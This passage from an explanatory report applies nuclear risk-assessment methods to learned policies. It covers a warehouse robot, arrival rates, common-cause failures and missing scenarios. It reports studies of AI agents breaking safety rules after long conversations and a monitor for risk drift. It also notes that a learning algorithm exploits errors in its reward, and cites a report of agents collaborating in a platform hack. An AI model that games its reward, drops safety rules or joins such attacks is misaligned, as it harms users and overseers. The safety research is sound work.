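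Recorded driving suggests that the choice of route and time matters. Arief, Glynn and Zhao (2018), in *An Accelerated Approach to Safely and Efficiently Test Pre-Production Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed one month of a public driving dataset. They called an encounter risky if another road user was within 10 feet and getting closer. The proportion of risky encounters varied between groups of routes and over the day, and it did not simply follow the amount of traffic. Fewer encounters were recorded between midnight and 4 a.m., but the proportion that were risky did not fall. Arief and colleagues suggest that tired drivers could explain this.

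They then used these risk figures to simulate two ways of choosing where and when to test an automated car. Choosing at random took 564 deployments to reach the required accuracy. A rule that began with low-risk conditions and admitted riskier ones as its estimates improved took 100, the minimum the simulation allowed. It also exposed the car to less risk per deployment, with no change in how the car drove. Arief and colleagues warn that results from conditions selected this way may not hold elsewhere.

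This evidence concerns routes and times of day and doesn't isolate the effect of a driving policy. It also mixes how often hazards arise with how well drivers respond to them, because a tired driver who lets a gap close may have met an ordinary hazard and responded badly. A direct test would give two policies the same list of destinations, let each choose its own route and speed, and count the hazards each encounters.

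### Reactor trips have become rarer

Nuclear operators change arrival rates too. Johnson and Ma count 1,971 general transients at pressurised-water reactors in 2,076.81 reactor critical years between 1988 and 2022, an average of 0.95 per year. But the rate fell from 3.15 in 1988 to 0.86 in 1998 and 0.37 in 2022, and the baseline for 2016–2020 is 0.43. An analyst who used the average for the whole period would get a rate more than double that baseline.

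General transients include turbine trips, spurious trips and partial losses of feedwater. Owners can make all of these rarer through maintenance and better equipment, which probably account for much of the fall. Loss of offsite power, which often begins outside the plant, averaged 0.029 per year over the same 35 years, equal to its 2009–2020 baseline.

The fall could have changed the risk considerably. The earlier core-damage table used an invented probability of 0.000002 that a general transient leads to core damage. With that probability and the 1988 rate, general transients would contribute 6.3 core-damage accidents per million reactor critical years, about as many as all five rows of that table combined.

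Removing mild trips also makes the average initiating event look more dangerous. Take the same five rows and change only the rate of general transients:

| | 1988 rate | 2016–2020 baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initiating events per reactor critical year | 3.21 | 0.49 |
| Core-damage accidents per million reactor critical years | 11.8 | 6.3 |
| Core-damage accidents per million initiating events | 3.7 | 13 |

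The core-damage frequency falls by almost half, while the average conditional probability rises by a factor of three and a half. A regulator who looked only at the conditional probability would conclude that the plant had become less safe.

When the NRC reviews new reactor designs, it uses the conditional containment failure probability together with the frequency of large releases. The conditional probability is the chance that the structure around the reactor fails to hold in the radioactive material once the core is damaged. A designer could improve this figure by adding core-damage accidents that the containment easily withstands, but this would not reduce the frequency of releases.

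Owners have little reason to add easy trips in any case, because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. They also modify their plants slowly, and engineers can examine each change. Nobody searches thousands of versions of a plant for the one that scores best against a fixed table of initiating-event frequencies. A reinforcement learning algorithm, by contrast, can try thousands of policies between one arrival estimate and the next, and it will exploit an error in the estimate if doing so raises the reward.

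### People who adapt and people who attack

Arrival rates can also change while the policy stays the same. Suppose the developer improves the brake, which lowers the new policy's violation probability from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁵ per encounter. Workers notice that the robot always stops, and within a few months they walk in front of it three times as often. Encounters rise from 0.05 to 0.15 per trip, and expected collisions rise from 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per trip. Halving the conditional probability reduces collisions only if the number of encounters less than doubles.

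The size of this response is invented, and the real effect could go in the opposite direction. Workers might keep well clear of a robot that brakes late, which would lower the arrival rate and make a bad policy look acceptable. Either way, an arrival rate measured in the robot's first week could be badly wrong a year later.

Someone who wants the robot to crash would look for the situation it handles worst. In the warehouse, that is a sensor dropout, which has a violation probability of 10⁻³. Dropouts contribute little to the total because they happen once a year. If someone used a bright lamp to cause 100 dropouts a year, the expected number of collisions from dropouts would be 0.1 a year, ten times the owner's limit.

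Dividing the target by arrival rate makes the robot more vulnerable to attack. The rarest situation, dropouts, gets the loosest limit (3.3 × 10⁻³), so the developer has the least reason to improve the robot in the situation where an attacker would get the best results.

The average of 10⁻³ may also include cases in which a collision is certain. Perhaps one sensor dropout in 1,000 happens while the robot is turning at full speed beside a person, and the robot always hits the person when it does. Someone who recreated those conditions would cause a collision every time.

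People can seek out a weak point without malice. A worker who finds that covering one sensor makes the robot skip a slow check might cover it on every shift.

Security engineers have the same difficulty with cyberattacks on industrial equipment. Sandia National Laboratories' *Top Event Prevention Analysis Using a Concept of Margin* (2024) describes the well-known problems of characterising "attack likelihood". It proposes a concept of margin to help choose which equipment to protect, and how heavily, without relying too much on traditional probability.

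For the robot, the owner could leave out the likelihood of an attack and limit the damage from one attacker:

expected collisions ≤ attempts before somebody intervenes × highest violation probability the attacker can bring about.

If the attacker has five attempts and the highest collision probability per attempt is 10⁻³, the expected number of collisions is at most 0.005, half of the annual allowance. If the attacker can make a collision certain, the first attempt is enough to exceed the allowance. The developer can calculate this bound without an arrival rate, but has to find the worst conditions before the attacker does.

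### Limiting the product

The busy-aisle problem disappears if the owner limits expected collisions over the whole trip and measures both factors under the policy the robot will use. During training, the algorithm would simulate complete trips and count the collisions in each. The robot would gain nothing from extra encounters, and the new policy would fail because its total is 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. This is the best available remedy because it limits the quantity the owner cares about.

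This approach works only if the simulator places people where they would be in the real warehouse. If simulated workers are spread evenly, a route through aisles that are busy in reality will appear no riskier than any other, and the policy will learn to take it because it is faster. The simulator would also need a model of how workers adapt to the robot, which may be much harder to build than a model of the aisles.

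A limit per trip also assumes a fixed number of trips. If a faster policy lets the owner send the robot on 20,000 trips a year instead of 10,000, a robot that exactly meets the limit of 10⁻⁶ will have 0.02 expected collisions a year, twice what the owner will tolerate. The owner has to recalculate the limit whenever the workload changes.

### Capping entries

The owner could instead keep the conditional limit and also cap encounters at 0.01 per trip. With a violation probability of at most 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter, expected collisions with people can't exceed 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ per trip. A breach of the cap would show up quickly, because encounters are far more common than collisions. In 1,000 trips, the old policy would have about 10 encounters and the busy-aisle policy about 50.

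But a cap can exclude good policies. A policy with 0.05 encounters per trip and a violation probability of 5 × 10⁻⁶ would have half as many expected collisions with people as the old policy, but it would break the cap. An unchanged robot would also break the cap in a busy season.

Counting entries might also discourage a safe response. American nuclear plants report their unplanned scrams (reactor trips) per 7,000 hours of critical operation, including trips that operators start by hand. In 2000 some industry representatives worried that operators might hesitate to shut down a reactor when necessary because the trip would add to the count. The NRC (2002) describes a six-month trial of a replacement measure at 13 plants, in which both measures recorded the same eight trips. But when NRC staff checked the 92 trips reported in 2000, before the trial, they found 13 that the replacement would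 probably have missed. The replacement also did not resolve the worry about hesitation, so the agency kept the existing measure.

The industry had raised operator hesitation as a possibility, and the NRC does not report a case of it. A robot could develop the same fault in training if its log recorded an encounter only when it braked hard. The policy could then reduce the number of recorded encounters by braking more gently, even when a person was close.

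A count of entries also doesn't measure how difficult they are. The NRC has a separate indicator for scrams with complications. *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* (Riti, 2026), written for the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, proposes abolishing it, arguing that it duplicates inspections that follow every unplanned scram. The indicator's threshold also has no quantitative link to core-damage frequency. The robot's owner would similarly struggle to decide how many hard encounters to allow without knowing how often they end in a collision.

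### Defining situations by outside events

Another remedy is to count only events that the policy can't cause. Nuclear data make this partly possible. In *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events*, Johnson and Ma (2024) distinguish power losses that begin with the weather or the grid from those that begin in the plant or its switchyard. Eight of the losses in their 1988–2022 record happened on 14 August 2003, during a blackout across the north-eastern United States that better maintenance inside those plants would not have prevented.

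In the warehouse, the owner could count every time a person crosses any aisle, whether or not the robot is nearby. Suppose this happens 100 times per trip. The old policy's 5 × 10⁻⁷ collisions per trip then correspond to a conditional probability of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per crossing, and the new policy's 10⁻⁶ collisions per trip correspond to 10⁻⁸ per crossing. With this count, the conditional probability doubles when expected collisions double, because it includes the chance that the robot is in the aisle the person is crossing.

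That makes it much harder to test. Most crossings happen nowhere near the robot, so a tester can no longer just place a person in front of the robot and count failures. The tester also has to simulate the robot's routes, which is nearly the same work as estimating the product of event frequency and failure probability for whole trips.

Some situations can't be treated as external to the policy. If hard driving overheats the sensors, the policy causes its own sensor dropouts, just as a plant's owner can cause a turbine trip by neglecting the turbine. A worker crossing the robot's path is an external event only as long as workers ignore the robot when they decide where to walk.

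### Re-estimating arrivals after a policy change

The owner can also keep the original method and remeasure the arrival rates for each new policy. A trial of 1,000 trips would take about five weeks and produce around 50 encounters under the busy-aisle policy, enough to estimate the encounter rate with a standard error of about 14%. The limit per encounter would fall to about 6.7 × 10⁻⁶, and the owner would reject the policy.

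The developer might then keep switching between the same two policies. Suppose the algorithm always picks the fastest policy that meets the current limit. Under the stricter limit, it picks a slow policy that uses quiet aisles, with 0.01 encounters per trip and a violation probability of 5 × 10⁻⁶. The owner measures this policy's arrival rate and relaxes the limit to 3.3 × 10⁻⁵. The algorithm returns to the busy aisles, where the policy has a violation probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵, and the owner has to tighten the limit again. Training against the product avoids this cycle because the algorithm accounts for the arrival rate of every policy it considers.

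New measurements still help check the simulator, and the owner should repeat them after release in case workers change their habits. They are much less informative about rare situations. If the new policy tripled the rate of sensor dropouts, to three in 10,000 trips, it would add 2 × 10⁻⁷ to expected collisions per trip, but the chance of seeing no dropouts in a 1,000-trip trial would still be 74%.

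## When failures are linked

The owner can misread the conditional violation probability even when the arrival rates are accurate. When an engineer gives a generator a 0.01 chance of failing to start, she means that about one in 100 apparently identical attempts would fail. The attempts differ in ways nobody tracks, such as a damp relay or air in a fuel line, so a second attempt may well succeed.

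Developers often run a trained policy deterministically, so the same input always produces the same action. If the robot doesn't brake for someone who steps out from behind a tall pallet in dim light, it won't brake the next time its cameras produce the same images. For such a policy, the chance v(s) that an entry beginning in state s ends in a violation is either 0 or 1, provided that s describes the scene completely, including how the person will move. A conditional violation probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵ then means that one entry in 20,000 begins in a state that always leads to a violation.

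Retrying does not help in those states. Neither does adding a second computer that runs the same policy on the same images, even if either computer can trigger the brakes. The second computer protects against a broken processor, but it misses the same people as the first.

Some policies choose their actions partly at random, so a second copy can help. If two copies choose independently, the chance that both fail is the average of v(s)², which is larger than p² if some states are more dangerous than others. If p is 5 × 10⁻⁵ and every state is equally dangerous, both copies fail with probability 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. If each copy instead fails half the time in one state in 10,000 and never in the rest, p is the same, but both copies fail with probability 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, so the second copy only halves the risk.

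### The beta factor

Nuclear engineers have long had this problem with hardware. A common-cause failure is the failure of several components from one shared cause, such as a maintenance error repeated on each of them. The beta-factor model is the simplest way to include it. The model splits each component's failure probability q into a shared part, βq, and an independent part, (1 − β)q. For two components,

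P(both fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)².

Suppose two generators each fail with probability 0.01. If the failures are independent, both fail with probability 10⁻⁴. If 5% of failures are shared, the result is

0.0005 + 0.0095² = 5.9 × 10⁻⁴,

nearly six times as high. Adding a third generator would lower the independent figure to 10⁻⁶, but the figure with shared failures would only fall to 5.0 × 10⁻⁴.

American plant assessments mostly use more detailed versions, the alpha-factor and multiple-Greek-letter models, as Ma notes in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*. These models can represent two out of three generators failing together. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates*, analysts estimate the parameters from real common-cause events found in the owners' event reports and equipment records, and the 2020 update uses the most recent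 15 years of data.

In 2024, emergency generators at American reactors failed to start eight times in 3,828 attempts. If two generators failed independently at that rate, both would fail to start about four times in a million. The plant models in Ma's study of emergency power give a mean failure probability of about 920 in a million (9.2 × 10⁻⁴) for systems that need one generator out of two, which is about 200 times as high. Shared causes explain only part of the gap, because the models also include faults in the surrounding electrical equipment and time out of service for maintenance, which was about 1.4% of operating time in 2024.

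The same arithmetic applies to the traffic-jam system that Werling and colleagues describe. The car is allowed to miss a blocked lane in at most one encounter in two million, and it brakes if at least two of its three sensing channels detect the obstacle. If the channels failed independently, each could miss about one obstacle in 2,450 and the car would still meet that limit. If 5% of each channel's misses affected all three at once (β = 5%), the car would exceed the limit by a factor of about 40. To meet it, each channel could miss no more than about one obstacle in 100,000. Radar, camera and lidar probably share fewer failures than identical generators do, but β would have to be well below 1% for the one-in-2,450 requirement to be nearly adequate.

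### Two reactors on one site

Links between reactors can matter as much as links between the parts of one reactor. Cooper and Kuritzky (2026), in *NRC-RES’ Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*, estimate how often both reactors at a two-reactor site would suffer core damage together. They first identified initiating events that could affect both reactors: loss of offsite power, loss of a shared cooling-water system called service water, earthquakes, high winds and certain fires. They then took the combinations of failures that account for most of one reactor's risk from these events and assigned each a coupling factor, c, the probability that the other reactor suffers the linked failure too.

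For one combination of failures, the formula is

both-reactor frequency = one-reactor frequency × share of initiating events that affect both × (c + q − cq),

where q is one reactor's conditional core-damage probability. The bracket is the chance that the second reactor fails through either the link or independent faults. The last term prevents double counting.

Most common-cause failures received a coupling factor, c, of 0.2. The factor was 1.0 for very large groups of identical components and for certain operator actions, such as restoring offsite power. Suppose a combination of failures damages one reactor's core once in a million years, half of the relevant initiating events affect both reactors, and q is 0.00012. Both cores would then be damaged about once in ten million years if c is 0.2, but only about once in 17 billion years if c is zero.

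Cooper and Kuritzky's total frequency for core damage in both reactors is 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per year of operation, compared with 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ for one reactor. About a tenth of each reactor's core-damage accidents would therefore involve the other reactor too. If accidents at the two reactors were independent, the chance of damage to both in one year would be about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, roughly 800 times lower. Earthquakes contribute 53% of the total for both reactors, and the model assumes that in the strongest earthquakes, damage to one core always means damage to both.

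The NRC team had few real cases from which to estimate the coupling factors, so it chose generic, deliberately pessimistic values. Its shortcut method can overstate the total further. But a rough figure for joint accidents is still useful, because the one-reactor frequency doesn't show how often they happen. At that frequency, the site would have an expected 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ damaged cores a year whether the accidents came singly or in pairs.

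### Software in reactor control systems

Engineers developed common-cause models for pumps, valves and generators, and these models fit software badly. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) searched 1,580 event reports from 2016 to 2023 and confirmed 43 that involved digital systems. Hardware caused 23 of these events and software caused 20. Digital failures caused 19 unexpected reactor trips, so software can affect the initiating-event frequency as well as the plant's response.

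A wider industry database contained 636 probable digital failures from 1997 to 2023. Software contributed to 178 of these, of which 109 have no known cause. The records often omit how many devices of each type the plants had, how long the devices ran and how often the plants called on them. Without those numbers, analysts cannot convert failure counts into failure rates or probabilities. Liu and colleagues conclude that the data are not yet sufficient for routine estimates of component reliability.

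Liu and colleagues distinguish internal from external common-cause failures, which analysts might otherwise combine. An internal failure disables redundant digital components, for instance when two processors run the same faulty program. An external failure begins with a single digital fault that affects several plant systems or misleads the operators. They recommend including external dependencies explicitly in the plant model and advise against forcing all software failures into one parameter meant for hardware. Many known software failures come from wrong settings, faulty logic or design errors, which, unlike wear, don't develop with age.

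The robot's failures could have both internal and external common causes. The internal cause is that every copy of its policy has the same flaws. The external cause arises if one image-recognition network feeds both the route planner and the emergency brake, because a single misread image can then defeat both. For identical deterministic policies that receive the same input, β is 1.

Liu and colleagues cite an earlier review by Brookhaven National Laboratory that found 97 digital events in reports from 2005 to 2015. Eighteen of them were confirmed or potential common-cause failures, which is a reason not to assume that shared software failures are rare. That fraction isn't a beta factor, because it counts events rather than component failures.

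### A thousand robots with one policy

Suppose 1,000 copies of the warehouse robot, all with the same policy, now work in similar warehouses. Each still has 100 encounters a year with people who step out, so the fleet has 100,000. At a violation probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter, the expected number of collisions is five a year.

If the failures are independent, the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution. It will be between one and ten in about 98% of years.

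Now suppose the policy is almost perfect unless it has one particular flaw, such as being unable to recognise people in a new kind of reflective jacket. There is a 1% chance that the flaw exists and the jackets come into use this year, in which case the violation probability is 5 × 10⁻³ per encounter. The average probability is still 0.01 × 5 × 10⁻³ = 5 × 10⁻⁵, and the expected number of collisions is still five.

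| | Independent failures | Shared flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected collisions in the year | 5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 2.2 | 50 |
| Chance of no collisions | 0.7% | 99% |
| Chance of more than 100 collisions | Practically zero | 1% |

With the shared flaw, the year will almost certainly bring either no collisions or about 500. Both fleets have a mean of five collisions, so they do equally well against a limit on the mean. By Markov's inequality, a mean of five allows at most a 1% chance of 500 or more collisions, but the flawed fleet reaches that maximum. A limit on the chance of any collision during the year would be worse, because it would favour the fleet with the shared flaw, which has a 1% chance of at least one collision, over the independent fleet, which has a 99.3% chance.

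### Repeated risks in one episode

Failures can also be linked within an episode, because what happens early in a task can change the risk of failure later. Two preprints from 2026 study this in AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as email and file systems.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, count safety-critical opportunities, the points in a task at which the agent could break a safety rule. At each one, the hazard is the chance of a violation given everything that has happened so far, with no violation yet. If the hazard is never below ε, each opportunity multiplies the chance of still being safe by at most 1 − ε. After n opportunities,

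P(at least one violation) ≥ 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at 0.01 and 100 opportunities, the chance of at least one failure is at least 63%. The formula doesn't require the failures to be independent, because each hazard is conditional on the history.

If the minimum hazard persists, an agent that keeps meeting such opportunities will almost surely break the rule eventually. But the agent has a real chance of never breaking it if the hazard shrinks fast enough. That chance is about 29% for hazards of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Shen and colleagues therefore give a condition under which violation is certain, without claiming that every agent meets it.

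Their experiment tests whether a long conversation raises the hazard. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to back up a file before deleting it. After dozens of harmless messages on other subjects, the user asks the agent to resume the task. In some runs the user repeats the backup rule, and in others the agent has to recall it from the earlier message. Each of the 103 scenarios has a long and a short history, with and without the reminder, which makes 412 test cases.

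OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the task unsafely in 1.0% of runs with a long history and a reminder, 12.4% with a long history and no reminder, and 1.0% with a short history and no reminder. In 11.5% of the matched pairs with long histories, the model was safe with the reminder and unsafe without it. That rate ranged from 6.8% to 27.8% across the seven models.

A developer who tests every emergency from a fresh start could therefore underestimate the conditional probability, in this case by a factor of 12. The average that gives pᵢ has to cover the histories that would precede each emergency in real use.

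Each scenario has only one sensitive action, so the experiment doesn't show what happens over many opportunities. With 11.5%, the formula gives a 71% chance of a violation after ten opportunities, but the data don't establish 11.5% as a minimum hazard at every step.

Shen and colleagues ran each scenario five times, giving 515 matched pairs per model, and calculated their uncertainty by resampling whole scenarios. For GPT-5.5 the 95% interval runs from 6.4% to 17.1%, about twice as wide as it would be if the 515 pairs were independent. The pairs give only about as much information as 140 independent ones, as one would expect if the model tends to fail in the same scenarios each time.

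Shen and colleagues also tested a defence with two layers. One reminds the agent of stored safety rules that apply to the task, and the other checks each proposed action against those rules before it takes effect. With both layers, they saw no unsafe completions by GPT-5.5. For a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, the results without a reminder from the user were:

| Defence | Unsafe completions |
| --- | --- |
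| None | 31.1% |
| Reminder layer only | 4.3% |
| Checking layer only | 2.1% |
| Both layers | 1.9% |

If the layers failed independently, the failure rate with both would be about 0.3%. The observed rate is 1.9%, six times higher, and the second layer adds almost no protection beyond the checking layer. The layers probably share a cause of failure. Both rely on a language model to extract the rule from the user's first message and to recognise later that it applies, so a mistake at either point can disable both. The rate was the same in all five repetitions, so two of the 103 scenarios failed each time, quite possibly the same two.

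Reading a confidential file and sending an email may each be harmless, but doing one after the other can leak data. In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) track how risk builds up over several steps. They sort an agent's position into five levels, from safe to violated, according to the most sensitive data it has read, the most powerful tool it has used and whether anyone can undo its actions. They estimated the chance of moving between levels from recorded runs of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The full set has 357 runs on 40 simulated tasks.

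The history made a large difference in some kinds of work. In research and communication tasks, an agent at the "mild" level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance was below 5% whatever the agent's level. A monitor that used these probabilities flagged 36 of the 38 test runs that ended in a violation, an average of 3.7 steps beforehand, and wrongly flagged 4 of the 34 safe runs.

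The 85% figure needs some caution because the software that labelled the runs could detect that an agent had sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not whether the email contained any of that data. Some of the violations may therefore have been harmless. All 100 communication runs also counted as violations, so the 85% mostly measures how soon a run received that label.

The model also assumes that the next risk level depends only on the present one, but a statistical test rejected this assumption. Using the last three levels instead of one raised prediction accuracy from 75% to 84%, although a monitor that used two levels detected no more violations. Dhodapkar and Pishori's finding that every agent would eventually violate safety if left unsupervised follows from the model's design, because its risk levels never fall and it has no state for finishing a task safely. The real runs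 averaged about eight steps, and nearly all the technical ones ended without a violation.

Agents can also act together. Many did so in the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an August report by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) for the AI evaluation organisation METR.

### Limiting clusters as well as the total

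Links between robots don't change the expected number of people hit, so someone who cares only about that number could ignore them. Links between the safeguards inside one robot do raise it, because a shared cause increases the conditional probability of failure, as it did for the two generators.

Whether 500 collisions in one year are worse than five a year for a century is partly a question of values, but there are also practical reasons to think they are. Hospitals can treat five injured people more easily than 500, and the robots' maker might be unable to compensate everyone. A regulator who considers the 500 collisions worse needs a second limit, for example that the chance of more than 50 collisions in a year must not exceed one in 10,000. The independent fleet would easily meet this limit, while the fleet with the shared flaw would exceed it by a factor of 100.

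That limit is hard to enforce during training. An algorithm that simulates one robot's trips separately never produces a bad year for the whole fleet. For each of many simulated years, the developer would have to draw one set of shared conditions, such as the kind of jacket people wear, and run the entire fleet under them. Even then, the simulation can't include a flaw that depends on something the developer left out, so the 1% for such flaws has to come from somebody's judgement.

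A rule for stopping the fleet is easier to apply. The maker could halt all 1,000 robots after the third collision in any calendar week. If failures were independent, this rule would halt the fleet in fewer than 1% of years. With the flaw, collisions would occur at nearly ten a week, so the third would usually come within a few days. If the shutdown took another day, the flaw would cause about four collisions instead of 500, and the expected total would fall from five to about 0.04. The rule works only if collisions are spread over time, so it would not help if a faulty map update sent every robot into a walkway in the same minute.

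The maker could also train two different policies and give each to half of the fleet. If each policy had an independent 1% chance of a flaw, the chance of 500 collisions would fall from 1% to 0.01%. The chance of about 250 collisions would be nearly 2%, and the expected number of collisions would still be five. But two policies trained on similar data are likely to share some flaws. With a coupling factor of 0.2, the value the NRC's team used for most links between its two reactors, the chance of 500 collisions would be about 0.2%, a fifth of the chance with one policy.

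## Situations missing from the list

The warehouse robot's total of 8 × 10⁻⁷ collisions per trip covers only the three situations in the analyst's table, so it leaves out collisions in any other situation. Suppose cleaning leaves the floor wet on one trip in 10,000, and the robot slides into somebody on one in 100 of those trips. Wet floors alone would then cause 10⁻⁶ collisions per trip, which is the owner's entire limit. If the analyst hadn't thought of wet floors, the total in the table would still be below that limit.

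Risk analysts call this the problem of completeness. An error in a listed row can make the total too high or too low, but an omission can only make it too low. Omissions also matter more when the listed total is small. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), written for the NRC, gives calculated core-damage frequencies for new reactor designs of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year. If analysts had missed one cause of core damage with a frequency of 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, the lowest of these figures would be too small by a factor of 26. Siu and colleagues note that assessments typically do not quantify uncertainty about completeness.

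### Events that regulators added later

American regulations require an owner to analyse a set of design basis events, the accidents that a plant's safety equipment must be able to handle. The original set left out two serious possibilities. One was station blackout, the loss of all alternating-current power. The other was a failure to shut down, in which an ordinary transient requires a reactor trip but the chain reaction continues. According to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in 2026, operating experience and risk studies led the agency to add requirements for both. The blackout rule, which dates from 1988, requires a plant to withstand a blackout for a specified time and then recover.

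Both accidents can start with a familiar initiating event, since losses of offsite power and general transients are well recorded. An analyst can therefore list every initiating event and still miss an accident sequence.

Analysts have also missed whole classes of causes. A fire damaged the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. The Reactor Safety Study, published the same year, included only a cursory analysis of what the fire implied for risk, and engineers developed detailed fire models afterwards. A French study later showed that, under some conditions, core damage could be about as frequent at low power or during shutdown as at full power. The NRC then sponsored shutdown studies of two American plants.

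A stable total can hide such omissions because overestimates of listed events can partly cancel the effect of missing ones. The Reactor Safety Study's estimate implied about 0.005 core-damage accidents a year in a fleet of 100 reactors. Siu and colleagues get the same figure for the American fleet of their time, but they call the match largely coincidental because the older study had no numerical estimates for earthquakes or fires. Early analysts also relied on expert judgement for some initiating-event frequencies, which operating data later showed were too high.

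### The worldwide accident record

If analysts often leave out important events, reactors should have more accidents than the calculations predict. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima Dai-ichi in Japan, several researchers estimated the frequency of core damage by dividing the number of accidents by the years of operation. Siu and colleagues collected their results and added one for the United States:

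| Accidents counted | Reactor-years | Accidents per reactor-year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 reactors, including some early ones | 14,400 | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 6 reactors: Fermi 1, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three at Fukushima | 15,400 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 4 reactors: Chernobyl and three at Fukushima | 14,500 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 reactor: Three Mile Island (United States only) | 3,840 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |

The calculated frequencies are much lower. For 61 American reactors, they range from about 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, with a mean of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. At that mean, we would expect 0.77 accidents in 15,400 reactor-years. If accidents were independent, the chance of six or more would be about one in 6,600. But the three at Fukushima were not, because the same earthquake and tsunami struck all three reactors. Counting them as one leaves four accidents, and the chance of four or more is about one in 125.

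The American record alone is much less surprising. The expected number of accidents in 3,840 reactor-years is 0.19, so the chance of at least one is about 17%.

After Fukushima, critics of the NRC argued that its risk assessments gave accident frequencies far below the historical record and had not predicted the accident. George Apostolakis, then an NRC commissioner, started the project that became Siu and colleagues' report to address these complaints. Siu and colleagues mainly object that dividing accidents by reactor-years treats all reactors as alike and unchanging. Calculated frequencies differ by more than a factor of ten even among American plants, and owners have made many changes to their plants since Three Mile Island. They conclude that the worldwide figures are too coarse for regulatory decisions, but that analysts should re-examine their models when the gap between historical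 and calculated frequencies is large.

The worldwide average accident rate is a poor estimate for any particular plant, but the accident record is still evidence of how well analysts find the ways a reactor can fail. Repairs after an accident address the cause it exposed, without showing how many other causes are missing from the list.

### Setting aside events judged too rare

An analyst can also leave out an event deliberately because it seems too rare to matter. The NRC's 2026 proposal would make this screening more formal. It responds to a May 2025 presidential order directing the agency to adopt "determinate and data-backed thresholds" so that safety assessments focus on credible risks.

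The proposed rule would define two categories of events. Design basis events would still determine which equipment has to meet the strictest quality requirements. Beyond-design-basis events would be rarer, and owners could analyse them with less conservative assumptions and handle them partly with ordinary equipment. The NRC's draft guide, DG-1454, gives thresholds for sorting events by initiating-event frequency, along with some qualitative criteria. Applicants could justify a different approach without asking for an exemption.

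The agency issued the proposal on 1 July 2026. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, was aiming for the commission to review a final rule around the end of the year or early in 2027. The definitions would be mandatory only for applications submitted at least 180 days after a final rule took effect. Existing owners could adopt them voluntarily.

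The traditional list of design basis events suits large water-cooled reactors, and designers of other types may have to analyse accidents that make little sense for their plants. Clear thresholds would let them spend that effort on more likely events and would make different reviewers more likely to reach the same decision.

The main risk of sorting initiating events by frequency alone is that frequency is only one of the two factors in the core-damage calculation. Suppose the threshold were 10⁻⁴ per year. An event with a frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per year would fall below it, but if that event always damaged the core, it would contribute eight times as much risk as the five initiating events in the earlier core-damage table combined. The NRC considered sorting whole accident sequences, which would include the plant's response, but this would typically require a full risk assessment, which the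 NRC's older licensing rules do not demand.

An event below the threshold would not automatically be dropped from the analysis, because the second category covers rare events that still need attention. The specific rules for station blackout and failure to shut down would remain. But the NRC acknowledges that some events without specific rules could be excluded as non-credible.

Operating data may also be too limited to support that judgement. For an event that has never occurred in 2,951.8 reactor critical years, the earlier Jeffreys estimate is 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ per year. An analyst needs other evidence, such as a physical model, to place the event's frequency below 10⁻⁴ per year. Splitting one event into narrower ones could also bring each one below the threshold, as with the test scenarios for cars. DG-1454 is meant to cover how analysts group events.

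A threshold can only classify events that somebody has already identified. In separate draft guidance, NRC staff called it essential to consider every source of radioactivity at the plant, every internal and external hazard, and every operating state. The agency's regulatory guide *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants* covers how to identify initiating events and the sequences that follow them.

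### Why a learned policy is harder to cover

An engineer can go through a reactor's systems and ask what would happen if each one failed. Initiating events are also easy to notice, because the reactor trips. The warehouse robot's policy responds to camera images, and nobody could list all the images it might receive.

The dangerous scenes may look harmless to a person. For example, a policy might mistake shrink-wrapped pallets under one kind of lamp for open floor, and drive into whoever is standing behind them. A safety engineer walking through the warehouse would have no reason to list that combination, because the danger comes from a flaw in this particular policy. Retraining might remove the flaw and create a different one, so the developer would have to search again after every update.

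Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, argue that engineers can specify and bound the ways a nuclear plant fails, but cannot do so for the most advanced AI systems, which have general-purpose abilities and work in open-ended settings. Station blackout and the Browns Ferry fire suggest that this overstates how well engineers can do this for nuclear plants. The difference between plants and these AI systems is still large, because analysts of a plant can at least start from its equipment.

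*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes another starting point, in a framework for assessing the risks general-purpose AI poses to society. Assessors consider four kinds of "aspect": the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular subjects, its affordances (what its tools and surroundings allow it to do) and the areas of life it could affect. They ask how each aspect could lead to harm, then trace causal paths forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. For the robot, an assessor might start from its ability to push a heavy shelf, or from a worker with a crushed foot.

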